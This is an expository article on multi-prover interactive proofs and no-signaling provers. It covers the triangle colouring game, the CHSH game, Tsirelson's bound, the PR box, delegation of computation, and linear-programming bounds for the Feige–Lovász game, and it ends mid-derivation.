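# No-signaling provers and the delegation of computation under weak isolation

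## What does a verifier gain by questioning provers separately?

In computational complexity theory, an interactive proof is a conversation in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with much less computing power that a statement is true. The verifier asks questions, then accepts or rejects. In a multi-prover interactive proof (MIP), the verifier questions two or more provers separately and compares their answers. Cryptographers invented both kinds of proof in the 1980s, and researchers have since used them to work out how a small computer can check the work of a large one. MIPs are more powerful because the provers are kept apart, which is hard to do in practice. The theory of no-signaling provers covers the case where this separation partly fails and the provers may coordinate their answers in any way that gives no prover information about another's question.

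### One prover

A proof system must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover gets the verifier to accept a true statement with high probability. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false statement with high probability, whatever the prover does. The course slides in MIT's *The Evolution of Proofs in Computer Science* set the probability of acceptance at 2/3 or more for a true statement and 1/3 or less for a false one. The exact thresholds hardly matter, because repeating the conversation shrinks both errors to $2^{-k}$ for any chosen $k$.

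Suppose a prover claims that two networks differ, meaning that no relabelling of the nodes turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, scrambles its labels, and asks the prover which one it started from. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same up to labels, the scrambled copy gives no information about which was picked, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. After twenty rounds, a lying prover has about a one in a million chance of having answered every round correctly.

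Interaction helps the verifier only if it tosses coins. Without them, as the cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai explains in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies* (2018), a prover could predict every question and send the whole conversation as a single document. Interactive proofs would then work only for problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions have short written proofs. With coins, they appear to work for many more. Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding which player can force a win in a game of polynomially many moves. The dated history in *Lecture Notes 22* lists the first of three connected results on 27 November 1989 and Shamir's on 26 December.

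The equation is also an upper limit. A single prover can convince the verifier of anything in PSPACE and of nothing outside it.

### Two provers and a triangle

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, added a second prover. They compared the two provers to suspects who work out a joint alibi before the police question them in separate rooms. The provers may agree on any strategy beforehand, but once the questioning starts, they cannot communicate or see each other's exchanges with the verifier.

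A triangle with corners A, B and C is enough to show the effect. The provers falsely claim that its corners can be coloured red and blue so that every edge joins different colours. This is easy to refute directly, but the verifier here looks at only one edge at a time, as it would have to with a graph too large to read. It picks one of the three edges at random and then one of that edge's two ends. It sends the edge to the first prover, who must name different colours for the two ends, and the chosen end to the second prover, who names one colour. The verifier accepts if both provers give that corner the same colour.

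If a single prover received both questions, it would pass every time. It would call one end of the edge red and the other blue, then repeat the relevant colour. In the next round it could make up new colours for another edge, since nothing forces its answers to be consistent between rounds.

Two isolated provers can't do this. The second prover sees only the name of a corner, so its strategy amounts to a list of three colours, one per corner. With three corners and two colours, some two corners on the list share a colour. When the verifier asks about the edge between them, the first prover has to name different colours, and at one end at least it will contradict the list. The provers can do no better than a plan like this one:

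| Edge sent to the first prover | First prover's answer | Second prover's list | Where they disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A–B | A red, B blue | A red, B blue | nowhere |
| B–C | B blue, C red | B blue, C red | nowhere |
| C–A | C red, A blue | C red, A red | at A |

The verifier catches the provers in one of the six equally likely combinations of edge and end, so they pass with probability 5/6. Complexity theorists call a one-round protocol for a fixed input a game, and its value is the highest acceptance probability that provers of a given kind can reach. The same count shows that the value is at most $1 - 1/(2m)$ for any graph with $m$ edges that cannot be properly coloured with the allowed colours. Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, analysed a similar game in which each prover colours a single corner of a cycle with an odd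 number $n$ of corners. Its value is $1 - 1/(2n)$, which for the triangle is again 5/6.

Repetition also helps a verifier that accepts a lie five times out of six. After twenty rounds with fresh random questions, the chance that lying provers pass every round falls below 3 percent. The provers need to be kept apart only from the time they receive their questions in a round until they have answered. Babai, Fortnow and Lund point out in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that a repeated cross-check of this sort still works if the provers talk between rounds, because the bound on each round holds whatever they said to each other earlier.

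### Why shared randomness is harmless and one bit of communication is not

Ben-Or and colleagues also give the provers a shared random tape in their definition, and use it in their own protocol. This seems dangerous because it lets the provers correlate their answers strongly. In the triangle game, they could roll a shared die before each round to decide which of the six question pairs will carry the mismatch, and toss a shared coin to decide whether to swap red and blue. Each prover's answers would look perfectly random on their own, but the two provers would agree five times out of six on every pair of questions.

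They would still pass no more often than before. Once the provers have read a particular random string $r$, the first prover's answer is a fixed function $a_r(s)$ of its question $s$, and the second's is a fixed function $b_r(t)$ of its question $t$. Write $\pi(s,t)$ for the probability that the verifier asks this pair, and let $V$ equal 1 when it accepts and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\Pr[\text{accept}] = \sum_r p(r) \sum_{s,t} \pi(s,t)\, V(a_r(s), b_r(t) \mid s,t) \;\le\; \max_r \sum_{s,t} \pi(s,t)\, V(a_r(s), b_r(t) \mid s,t).$$

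The left side is an average over deterministic plans, and an average cannot exceed its largest term, so the provers do at least as well by fixing the best string in advance. A strategy is local if each prover's answer depends only on its own question and on randomness the provers shared beforehand. Soundness in the ordinary multi-prover model means soundness against local strategies.

Communication breaks the argument because $b_r$ then depends on $s$ as well as $t$. In the triangle game, one bit is enough. The provers follow the plan in the table, but the first prover tells the second whether its edge is C–A. If it is, the second prover answers blue for A; otherwise it answers red. The provers now pass all six cases, and the verifier learns nothing from the cross-check. Babai and colleagues remark that the timing of messages could also convey information. Their definition excludes this,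 and they suggest fixing the schedule of the whole conversation in advance so that the timing never depends on what anyone has said.

### What two provers can prove

In the triangle game, the second prover served to hold the first to a table of answers fixed before any questions were asked. Babai and colleagues distinguish a prover, who can adapt each answer to the earlier questions, from an oracle, a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question. An oracle is in effect a very long written proof that the verifier can read at any point. To simulate an oracle with two provers, the verifier asks the first prover all its questions, then asks the second prover one of them, chosen at random. If there are at most $n^c$ questions, where $n$ is the length of the input, a false claim escapes detection with probability at most $1 - n^{-c}$. Repeating the procedure $n^{c+1}$ times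 brings this probability below $e^{-n}$.

In 1988 Ben-Or and colleagues did not know whether two provers could prove more than one prover could. Babai and colleagues later showed that two provers can prove exactly the problems in NEXP, those whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. This result is written MIP = NEXP. The solution may be exponentially long, too long for the verifier to read, yet the verifier still runs in polynomial time. The result surprised researchers, who had suspected that even some problems well inside PSPACE were out of reach for such proofs. Using more than two provers does not extend the class, since two can simulate many. One direction of the theorem is easy, because an exponential-time machine can guess the provers' answer tables and try every outcome of the verifier's coins. The colouring check is too weak to prove the other direction, because with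 exponentially many edges a gap of $1/2m$ is too small to detect in polynomial time. The proof therefore has to encode the solution so that any error shows up in many places.

Most complexity theorists believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it, so how much the verifier gains is uncertain. Babai and colleagues note that it follows without any unproved assumption that some problems with no polynomial-time algorithm have proofs that a randomised polynomial-time verifier can check.

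Multi-prover proofs also led to a new kind of written proof, the probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), a long text that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen places. One can construct a PCP from a one-round protocol by writing down each prover's answer to every question the verifier might ask. According to the later PCP theorem, one can rewrite any proof of length $T$ as a PCP of length polynomial in $T$, of which the verifier reads only three bits to catch a false statement with constant probability. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) wrote in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* that a single reliable PC could monitor a "herd of supercomputers" running untrustworthy software.

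### The delegation problem

That picture is close to what computer scientists now call the delegation problem, in which a weak client hands a computation of $T$ steps to an untrusted server and wants evidence that the result is right. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008), in *Delegating Computation*, gave the example of SETI@home, which split radio-telescope data among volunteers' computers to search for extraterrestrial signals. A malicious volunteer could falsely report that a stretch of data contains no signal. The platform's advice was to give each task to several volunteers and assume that most answer correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues chose not to make that assumption.

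A good delegation scheme must meet three requirements. Checking the proof must take much less than $T$ steps, or the client may as well do the computation itself. Producing the proof must take time polynomial in $T$, and the scheme must be sound.

None of the proof systems above meets every requirement. Multi-prover proofs come closest. Their questions and answers can have length polylogarithmic in $T$, and the honest provers run in time polynomial in $T$, but the client needs two isolated servers. A PCP is at least as long as the computation, so the client would take too long just to receive it. The client could leave the PCP with the server and ask for single bits, but Goldwasser and colleagues observe that something must then stop the server from changing the proof after the questions begin.

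The original single-prover protocols for PSPACE had an efficient verifier but a very slow prover. For a computation that uses memory $S$, Kalai estimates the honest prover's running time at about $2^{S^2}$. Goldwasser and colleagues reduced this to a polynomial for computations that parallelise well, with a verifier that runs in nearly linear time. Such proofs are called "doubly efficient", and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies them to AI safety. Progress has been slower for computations that use little memory but don't parallelise. For a computation that takes $T$ steps, *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (2026) gives a prover whose running time is polynomial in $T$ and $S$, and a verifier whose running time grows as $2^{O(\sqrt{\log T})} \cdot S^2$, up to smaller factors. When the memory is polynomial in the input length $n$, the verifier therefore runs in polynomial time for computations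 of up to about $n^{\log n}$ steps. Some computations use nearly as much memory as time, however, and under standard beliefs IP = PSPACE rules out efficiently verifiable single-prover proofs for them.

A client can avoid the limit by accepting an argument instead of a proof. A proof in the strict sense is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, while an argument is sound only against provers with limited computing power, typically those that cannot break some cryptographic assumption, such as the hardness of factoring large numbers. This weaker guarantee is usually reasonable for a client worried about real servers, and it allows the client to use encryption.

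A verifier can use either of two cryptographic tools to put the questions for several provers to one machine while hiding the questions from it. Private information retrieval (PIR) lets a client read an entry of a server's database without the server learning which entry it was. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, so a server can work out an encrypted answer to an encrypted question without learning what was asked. FHE is the stronger tool, but PIR is enough for this purpose.

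### The difficulty of making provers answer locally

Multi-prover proofs depend on local answers for their power, and a verifier has no simple way to ensure that answers are local. Kalai considers it unrealistic to assume that provers don't communicate in the cryptocurrency setting. For cloud computing, she considers the assumption perhaps too strong, and at the very least expensive to satisfy.

Even perfect isolation does not guarantee that a cross-check will catch cheating provers. Holden and Kalai (2020), in *Non-Signaling Proofs with O(√log n) Provers are in PSPACE*, point out that provers in separate rooms with no channel between them may still share quantum entanglement, which sends no messages but can correlate their answers in ways that no shared random string can. Cleve and colleagues give a logical formula of 24 clauses that no assignment of true and false can satisfy. The verifier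 asks one prover for values that satisfy a random clause and the other for the value of one variable in that clause. Provers without entanglement must fail on at least one of the 72 possible question pairs, but provers who share the right entangled state pass every time.

Stopping messages between provers is therefore a weaker condition than making them answer locally, and it is the one that walls, distance or encryption might plausibly impose.

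## Which correlations carry no signal?

This weaker condition depends only on the statistics of the provers' answers, not on how the provers arrive at them. A joint strategy for two provers is then a table of probabilities $p(a,b \mid x,y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the questions to the first and second prover and $a$ and $b$ are their answers. The provers could produce the same table with a shared die, an entangled state or a telephone line.

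A table is no-signaling if neither prover's answers, taken alone, depend on the question to the other. The first prover's own statistics, its marginal, come from adding up over everything the second prover might have answered, and this sum must not change when $y$ changes. The same must hold with the roles reversed:

$$\sum_b p(a,b \mid x,y) = \sum_b p(a,b \mid x,y') \quad \text{for all } a, x, y, y',$$

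$$\sum_a p(a,b \mid x,y) = \sum_a p(a,b \mid x',y) \quad \text{for all } b, y, x, x'.$$

The two answers together may still depend on both questions. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum write in *Delegation for Bounded Space* that each answer can depend on the other questions "as a function, but not as a random variable". If the verifier changes $y$, the first prover's answer in that round may change, but the probability of each answer stays the same.

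No-signaling provers can still correlate their answers in ways that local provers cannot, as the triangle game shows. Suppose a coin toss decides which end of the edge the first prover calls red, and the second prover always names the colour that the first gave to the chosen corner. The first prover gives each of the two proper colourings with probability 1/2, whichever corner the second prover received. The second prover answers red or blue with probability 1/2 each, whichever edge the first received. Neither prover learns anything about the other's question, yet the verifier accepts every time, while local provers fail one time in six. Kalai and colleagues use the same strategy to defeat a two-prover check for colouring a graph with three colours.

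### The CHSH game

Physicists and computer scientists usually study these correlations in an even smaller game. It takes its name from John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who published the inequality behind it in 1969. The verifier picks two independent random bits and sends $x$ to the first prover and $y$ to the second. Each prover answers with one bit, and they win if

$$a \oplus b = x \wedge y.$$

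Here $a \oplus b$ (XOR) is 0 when the two answers are equal and 1 when they differ, and $x \wedge y$ (AND) is 1 only when both questions are 1. The provers must therefore agree unless both questions are 1, in which case they must disagree.

A deterministic local plan consists of four bits: the first prover's answers $a_0$ and $a_1$ to the questions 0 and 1, and the second prover's answers $b_0$ and $b_1$. To win every time, the plan would have to satisfy

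$$a_0 \oplus b_0 = 0, \quad a_0 \oplus b_1 = 0, \quad a_1 \oplus b_0 = 0, \quad a_1 \oplus b_1 = 1.$$

Each bit appears twice across the four left sides, so their XOR is 0. The XOR of the right sides is 1, so at least one equation must fail. If both provers always answer 0, only the last equation fails. Shared randomness can't improve on the best deterministic plan, so the local value is 3/4.

Provers who share entanglement do better. Suppose each prover holds one of two entangled photons, and measuring their polarisations gives the same result with probability $\cos^2$ of the difference between the measurement angles. The first prover measures at 0° for question 0 and at 45° for question 1, and the second at 22.5° and −22.5°. For three of the four question pairs the angles are 22.5° apart, so the provers agree with probability $\cos^2(\pi/8) \approx 0.854$. When both questions are 1, the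 angles are 67.5° apart and the provers disagree with the same probability. They therefore win about 85.4 percent of the time for every pair of questions.

Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no quantum strategy does better. His bound is usually stated for a sum of correlations. Let $E_{xy}$ be the probability that the answers agree minus the probability that they differ, and let

$$S = E_{00} + E_{01} + E_{10} - E_{11}.$$

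The chance of winning is $1/2 + S/8$. Local strategies reach $S = 2$, and Tsirelson's bound is $S \le 2\sqrt{2}$. One proof goes as follows. In quantum theory, a measurement with results $+1$ and $-1$ corresponds to an operator whose square is the identity. Write $A_0, A_1$ for the first prover's operators and $B_0, B_1$ for the second's. Each $A$ commutes with each $B$, because they act on separate systems. If $\hat S$ is the operator whose average is $S$, multiplying out gives

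$$\hat S^2 = 4 - [A_0, A_1][B_0, B_1], \qquad [A_0,A_1] = A_0A_1 - A_1A_0.$$

If either prover's two measurements commute, the last term vanishes and $S$ is at most 2. In general each bracket has size at most 2, so $\hat S^2$ is at most 8.

### A box that always wins

Arithmetic alone would allow $S = 4$, and a no-signaling table reaches it. Physicists call it the Popescu–Rohrlich box, or PR box, and think of it as a device with an input and an output at each end. For each pair of questions, it splits the probability evenly between the two winning pairs of answers:

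| Questions $(x,y)$ | Answers (0,0) | Answers (0,1) | Answers (1,0) | Answers (1,1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0,1) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1,0) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In every row, the first two entries sum to 1/2, which is the probability that the first prover answers 0. The first and third entries also sum to 1/2, which is the probability that the second prover answers 0. Each prover is therefore equally likely to answer 0 or 1, whatever the other was asked.

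If no-signaling provers always win, each of their answers must be a fair coin flip. Let $\alpha_x$ and $\beta_y$ be the probabilities that the first and second prover answer 0 to questions $x$ and $y$. The first three question pairs require $\alpha_0 = \beta_0$, $\alpha_0 = \beta_1$ and $\alpha_1 = \beta_0$, so all four probabilities are equal. The last pair requires $\alpha_1 = 1 - \beta_1$, so they all equal 1/2. The PR box is therefore the only no-signaling table that wins every time, and a table that always won with biased answers would carry a signal.

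With ordinary equipment, the provers can imitate the box by sending one bit. The first prover answers with a shared random bit $r$ and sends $x$ to the second, who answers $r \oplus (x \wedge y)$, as Barrett, Linden and colleagues describe in *Non-local correlations as an information theoretic resource*. They also prove that imitating $n$ boxes with messages in one direction takes at least $n$ bits. Because the definition of no-signaling restricts only the answers, provers can talk in secret and still count as no-signaling, provided their answers reveal nothing about what they said.

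### From local to signaling

Every local strategy is also a quantum one, since entangled provers can ignore their entanglement. Every quantum strategy is no-signaling, because measuring one part of an entangled state leaves the statistics of the other part unchanged. The sets are nested, and each is strictly larger than the one before:

| Kind of strategy | Best chance of winning the CHSH game | An example outside the next smaller set |
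| --- | --- | --- |
| Local | 3/4 | (smallest set) |
| Quantum | about 0.854 | measuring entangled photons at the angles above |
| No-signaling | 1 | the PR box |
| Signaling | 1 | the second prover answers $x$ |

Signaling and no-signaling strategies can both win the CHSH game every time, so the game cannot be used to distinguish them. For example, the provers always win if the first answers 0 and the second answers $x \wedge y$, but this strategy signals because the second prover's answer equals the first prover's question, $x$, whenever $y = 1$.

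Adding enough noise to the PR box makes its correlations quantum, and adding more makes them local. Suppose the provers use the box with probability $w$ and otherwise answer with two independent fair coins, so that they win with probability $(1+w)/2$. A quantum strategy can produce the same table when $w \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, and a local strategy can when $w \le 1/2$.

Barrett and colleagues describe the whole no-signaling set for one-bit questions and answers. It is an eight-dimensional solid with flat faces and 24 corners, and every no-signaling table is a weighted average of the corners. Sixteen corners are the deterministic local plans, and the other eight are PR boxes, identical up to relabelling the questions and answers. The faces are flat because the set is defined entirely by linear equations and inequalities, so linear programming can find the best no-signaling strategy.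 The quantum set is much harder to describe because it has curved boundaries and infinitely many extreme points.

Allowing more strategies never lowers the value of a game, so a proof that is sound against every no-signaling strategy is also sound against entangled provers, whose strategies are all no-signaling. Kalai expects this protection to hold even if quantum mechanics is replaced, because a signal faster than light could carry information from the future to the past, and physicists are unlikely to accept a theory that permits this. But the verifier loses some checks that catch local provers, such as the triangle game and the CHSH game, because no-signaling provers can always win them.

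### Why the definition must cover groups of provers

With $k$ provers, write $q = (q_1, \dots, q_k)$ for the questions and $a = (a_1, \dots, a_k)$ for the answers. For a group $G$ of provers, let $q_G$ and $a_G$ be the questions and answers of its members. Kalai calls a strategy no-signaling if, for every group $G$ and every two lists of questions $q$ and $q'$ with $q_G = q'_G$,

$$\Pr[a_G = \alpha \mid q] = \Pr[a_G = \alpha \mid q'] \quad \text{for every } \alpha.$$

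Even if the members of a group pool their answers, they learn nothing about the questions put to anyone outside it.

It might seem enough to require this of each prover separately. Three provers with one-bit questions and answers show that it isn't. Let $a_1$ be a fair coin, let $a_2 = a_1 \oplus q_3$, and let $a_3$ be another fair coin. Each answer is then 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the questions are, so every prover passes when tested alone. But

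$$a_1 \oplus a_2 = q_3,$$

so the first two provers together can read the third prover's question. This is the one-time pad from cryptography: $a_2$ is an encrypted copy of $q_3$, and $a_1$ is the key. Even testing two of the three pairs would miss the leak, because $a_1$ and $a_3$ are independent fair coins, and so are $a_2$ and $a_3$.

A verifier that compares answers from several provers needs a condition on every group of provers, which is that the joint distribution of the group's answers doesn't depend on the questions sent to provers outside it. There are $2^k$ groups, but not all of them need to be checked separately. Barrett and colleagues show for three parties that it is enough if no single party can signal to the other two combined, and the same reasoning works for $k$ provers. If changing one question never affects the joint distribution of everyone else's answers, one can change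 the questions outside a group one at a time without affecting the distribution of the group's answers.

Physicists have studied a case much like the three-prover example. In *Jamming non-local quantum correlations* (1996), Grunhaus, Popescu and Rohrlich imagine an experimenter who presses a button to change the correlation between two distant colleagues' results, without changing either colleague's results taken alone. In *Causality and Nonlocality as Axioms for Quantum Mechanics* (1997), Popescu and Rohrlich state two conditions under which this "jamming" would not violate relativity. Neither colleague can detect the button press from their own results, and the two can compare results only at places and times that a light signal from the button press could have reached. Quantum mechanics does not allow jamming, but a different theory might.

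Physicists disagree about what this means for the standard definition. *Relativistic Causality vs. No-Signaling as the limiting paradigm for correlations* (2016) argues that relativity, understood as a ban on causal loops, can impose weaker conditions on several parties than the usual ones. *The standard no-signalling constraints in Bell scenarios are neither sufficient nor necessary* (2023) challenges the claim that these weaker conditions are exactly what relativity requires. *Jamming Extensions of Quantum Correlations Lead to Hidden Superluminal Signaling* (2026) argues against jamming. For a verifier relying on distance, the speed of light may guarantee the condition on groups only if the provers are suitably placed. Encryption with a separate key for each question does not depend on geometry. If an efficient prover's first two answers revealed the third question, someone holding only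 the first two keys could use that prover to break the encryption of the third.

### Signals too faint to detect

A one-time pad hides a message perfectly, but the homomorphic encryption used for delegation hides it only from observers with limited computing power. A theory meant to cover such encryption therefore has to relax the exact definition. Kalai and colleagues call provers $\delta$-no-signaling if, for every group $G$ and every $q$ and $q'$ that agree on $G$,

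$$\max_{E} \big|\Pr[a_G \in E \mid q] - \Pr[a_G \in E \mid q']\big| \le \delta,$$

where $E$ ranges over all sets of possible answers. The left side is the statistical distance between the two distributions. It measures how well an observer with unlimited computing power could tell them apart from one sample. A strategy is statistically no-signaling if this distance is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below $1/\lambda^c$ for every fixed $c$ as the security parameter $\lambda$ grows. The security parameter is a number, such as a key length, that the user raises for more security.

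Suppose the second prover repeats the first prover's question with probability $2^{-\lambda}$ and otherwise tosses a coin. This violates the exact definition of no-signaling, but no observer could exploit the leak in any reasonable number of rounds.

A strategy is computationally no-signaling if no efficient test can distinguish, with more than negligible advantage, the distributions of one prover's answer under two different questions to the other prover, even if those distributions are far apart. Suppose the second prover's answer is an encryption of the first prover's question $x$. An observer with unlimited time could break the encryption and read $x$, so the strategy is not statistically no-signaling. But an efficient observer without the key cannot tell an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1, so the strategy is computationally no-signaling.

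Each relaxation gives cheating provers more strategies, so soundness becomes harder to prove. A proof that is sound against computationally no-signaling provers is also sound against statistically and exactly no-signaling ones.

### Why does nature stop short of the box?

Physicists studied no-signaling correlations before computer scientists did. Khalfin and Tsirelson (1985) and Rastall (1985), in *Locality, Bell's theorem, and quantum mechanics*, examined them while investigating Bell inequalities, the limits that local strategies must obey but quantum experiments exceed. They drew wide attention after Popescu and Rohrlich reintroduced them in 1994.

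In *Nonlocality as an axiom for quantum theory*, Rohrlich and Popescu (1995) observe that special relativity follows from two simple axioms, whereas the axioms of quantum mechanics are numerous and have no obvious physical meaning. They ask whether quantum mechanics might also follow from two principles: that nonlocal correlations exist, and that no signal can travel faster than light. If so, the second principle ought to explain why $S$ cannot exceed $2\sqrt{2}$ in quantum mechanics.

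It does not. Their counterexample is an imaginary pair of particles whose spins each come out up or down with equal probability along any axis. The correlation between the two results depends only on the angle between the axes. It is $+1$ up to 45°, falls smoothly to $-1$ at 135°, and stays there. One can choose the four axes so that three pairs are 45° apart and the fourth is 135° apart, which gives

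$$S = 1 + 1 + 1 - (-1) = 4.$$

The ban on signals therefore permits much stronger correlations than quantum mechanics does, and so the question became why nature does not use them.

One answer comes from communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something that depends on both their inputs. Wim van Dam showed that PR boxes make nearly all such problems trivial. Suppose Alice holds an $n$-bit string $u$, Bob holds an $n$-bit string $v$, and Bob wants to know a single bit $f(u,v)$. One can always write

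$$f(u,v) = \bigoplus_{i} \big( f(u,i) \wedge [v = i] \big),$$

where $i$ runs over all $n$-bit strings and $[v = i]$ is 1 if $v$ equals $i$ and 0 otherwise. Alice can compute every $f(u,i)$ alone, and Bob every $[v=i]$. For each $i$, they feed these two bits into a fresh PR box and get outputs whose XOR is the product. Alice then XORs all her outputs into one bit and sends it to Bob, who XORs it with all of his to get $f(u,v)$. The method may need $2^n$ boxes, but it never needs more than one bit of communication. By contrast, Barrett and colleagues note that some problems require at least $n$ bits even with unlimited entanglement.

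Anyone who believes that distributed computation can't require so little communication must also believe that PR boxes can't exist. This argument doesn't fully explain Tsirelson's bound, however, because researchers have proved the collapse of communication complexity only for boxes that exceed the bound by a certain margin.

In 2009, Pawłowski and colleagues proposed a principle called information causality, which closes this gap for the CHSH game. Alice holds a list of independent random bits and may send Bob $m$ bits. Bob then receives a random position in the list and tries to guess the bit there. According to the principle, the information his guesses give about Alice's bits, summed over all positions, cannot exceed $m$.

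A PR box breaks this rule with a list of two bits, $u_0$ and $u_1$, and one bit of communication. Alice puts $x = u_0 \oplus u_1$ into the box, gets $a$, and sends $u_0 \oplus a$. Bob puts in the position $k$ that he wants, gets $b$, and computes

$$(u_0 \oplus a) \oplus b = u_0 \oplus \big(k \wedge (u_0 \oplus u_1)\big) = u_k.$$

The receiver can recover either bit with certainty, though not both, so the information available to him about each bit adds up to 2 bits after a 1-bit message. Pawłowski and colleagues showed that any box exceeding Tsirelson's bound allows some violation of this kind, while quantum mechanics never does.

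Rohrlich (2015), in *A reasonable thing that just might work*, reaches the same bound by adding a third axiom to the original two. He requires the correlations to have a classical limit consistent with relativity, and shows that stronger-than-quantum correlations do not have one. He remains uneasy about taking nonlocality as an axiom and considers replacing it with a form of causation backwards in time.

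These arguments explain the value $2\sqrt{2}$ but much less of the rest of the curved boundary around the quantum set. *Generalizations of Boxworld* (2012) described it as an open question whether any single physical principle allows all quantum correlations and excludes all others. Researchers have since constructed a set of "almost quantum" correlations, slightly larger than the quantum set, that satisfies several of the proposed principles. Numerical evidence suggests that this set also satisfies information causality. If so, these principles combined would not single out the quantum set for two provers with one-bit questions and answers.

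## How is the best no-signaling strategy computed?

Linear programming is the standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and it finds the best no-signaling strategy for any game small enough to write down. The unknowns are the entries of the provers' table, one variable $p(a,b \mid x,y)$ for each combination of questions and answers. As before, $\pi(x,y)$ is the probability that the verifier asks the pair $(x,y)$, and $V$ is 1 when it accepts and 0 otherwise. The program is

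$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{x,y} \pi(x,y) \sum_{a,b} V(a,b \mid x,y)\, p(a,b \mid x,y) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \textstyle\sum_b p(a,b \mid x,y) = p_1(a \mid x) \quad \text{for all } a,x,y, \\
& \textstyle\sum_a p(a,b \mid x,y) = p_2(b \mid y) \quad \text{for all } b,x,y, \\
& \textstyle\sum_{a,b} p(a,b \mid x,y) = 1 \quad \text{for all } x,y, \qquad p \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

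The objective is the probability that the verifier accepts. The first two constraints are the no-signaling conditions, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the provers' marginals. The third, normalisation, makes each row of the table a probability distribution.

With one-bit questions and answers there are four question pairs and four answer pairs, so the table has 16 variables. Normalisation gives four equations. The marginal conditions give four more for each prover, one for each combination of question and answer. Four of these twelve equations are redundant, because if a prover's chance of answering 0 doesn't change with the other prover's question, its chance of answering 1 can't change. That leaves eight independent equations, so the no-signaling solid described earlier has dimension $16 - 8 = 8$.

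Standard algorithms solve a linear program in time polynomial in its size, but even a rough approximation of a game's local value is hard to compute. No-signaling provers are therefore easier to analyse than local ones, although they can do more. Ito (2009) notes in *Polynomial-Space Approximation of No-Signaling Provers* that the no-signaling value is often useful as an upper bound on what entangled provers can achieve.

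### A game that no-signaling provers sometimes lose

For the triangle game and the CHSH game the program returns 1. It returns less for a small game that takes its name from Uriel Feige, Lance Fortnow and László Lovász. The verifier picks $(x,y)$ uniformly from $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and accepts if

$$(a \vee x) \ne (b \vee y),$$

where $\vee$ (OR) is 0 only when both bits are 0. A prover who receives the question 1 has no influence on the result, because its side of the comparison is 1 whatever it answers. The other prover must then answer 0. If both questions are 0, the two answers must differ.

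Let $p$ be the probability that the first prover answers 0 to the question 0, and let $q$ be the same probability for the second prover. The provers win on $(0,1)$ with probability $p$ and on $(1,0)$ with probability $q$. On $(0,0)$ they can win only if at least one of them answers 1, which happens with probability at most $(1-p)+(1-q)$. Their overall chance is therefore at most

$$\tfrac13\big[(2-p-q) + p + q\big] = \tfrac23.$$

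Provers who always answer 0 lose on $(0,0)$ and win on the other two pairs, so the value is exactly 2/3. Because their strategy is local, neither entanglement nor any other no-signaling correlation helps in this game.

The bound depends on $p$ being the same for $y=0$ and $y=1$. If the first prover could learn $y$, it would answer 1 when $y=0$ and 0 when $y=1$, the second prover would always answer 0, and they would win every time.

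### The bound as a certificate

Every linear program has a companion, its dual, in which each feasible solution gives an upper bound on the value of the original. For a game, one can think of a dual solution as a scheme of credits that the verifier pays the provers for their answers. These credits prove the bound of 2/3:

| Questions $(x,y)$ | Verifier accepts if | First prover's credit | Second prover's credit |
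| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | $a \ne b$ | 1 if $a=1$ | 1 if $b=1$ |
| (0,1) | $a = 0$ | 1 if $a=0$ | 0 |
| (1,0) | $b = 0$ | 0 | 1 if $b=0$ |

Whenever the verifier accepts, the provers earn at least one credit between them, so the chance of acceptance is at most the expected total. The first prover can earn a credit only on the question 0, by answering 1 when $y=0$ or 0 when $y=1$. Both cases have probability 1/3, and its answer has the same distribution in both, so it earns 1/3 on average whatever its strategy. The second prover also earns 1/3 on average, so the chance of acceptance is at most 2/3.

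In general, write $u_1(x,y,a)$ and $u_2(x,y,b)$ for the credits, and $z_1(x)$ and $z_2(y)$ for caps on what each question can contribute. The dual, in the form Ito uses, is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \textstyle\sum_x z_1(x) + \sum_y z_2(y) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & u_1(x,y,a) + u_2(x,y,b) \ge V(a,b \mid x,y), \\
& z_1(x) \ge \textstyle\sum_y \pi(x,y)\,u_1(x,y,a), \\
& z_2(y) \ge \textstyle\sum_x \pi(x,y)\,u_2(x,y,b), \qquad u_1,u_2 \ge 0,
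\end{aligned}
$$

with each constraint holding for all questions and answers that appear in it. In the example, $z_1(0) = z_2(0) = 1/3$ and $z_1(1) = z_2(1) = 0$. By the strong duality theorem, the best credit scheme always matches the best strategy exactly. Anyone who claims a particular no-signaling value can therefore prove it with one strategy and one credit scheme.

The same game also shows that repetition can fail to help a verifier. Researchers first conjectured that if provers win a game with probability at most $v$, they win $n$ simultaneous copies with probability at most $v^n$. For two copies of this game that would be 4/9. Suppose instead that each prover answers each copy with the question it received for the other one: $a_1 = x_2$, $a_2 = x_1$, $b_1 = y_2$ and $b_2 = y_1$. Both copies then come down to the same condition,

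$$x_1 \vee x_2 \ne y_1 \vee y_2,$$

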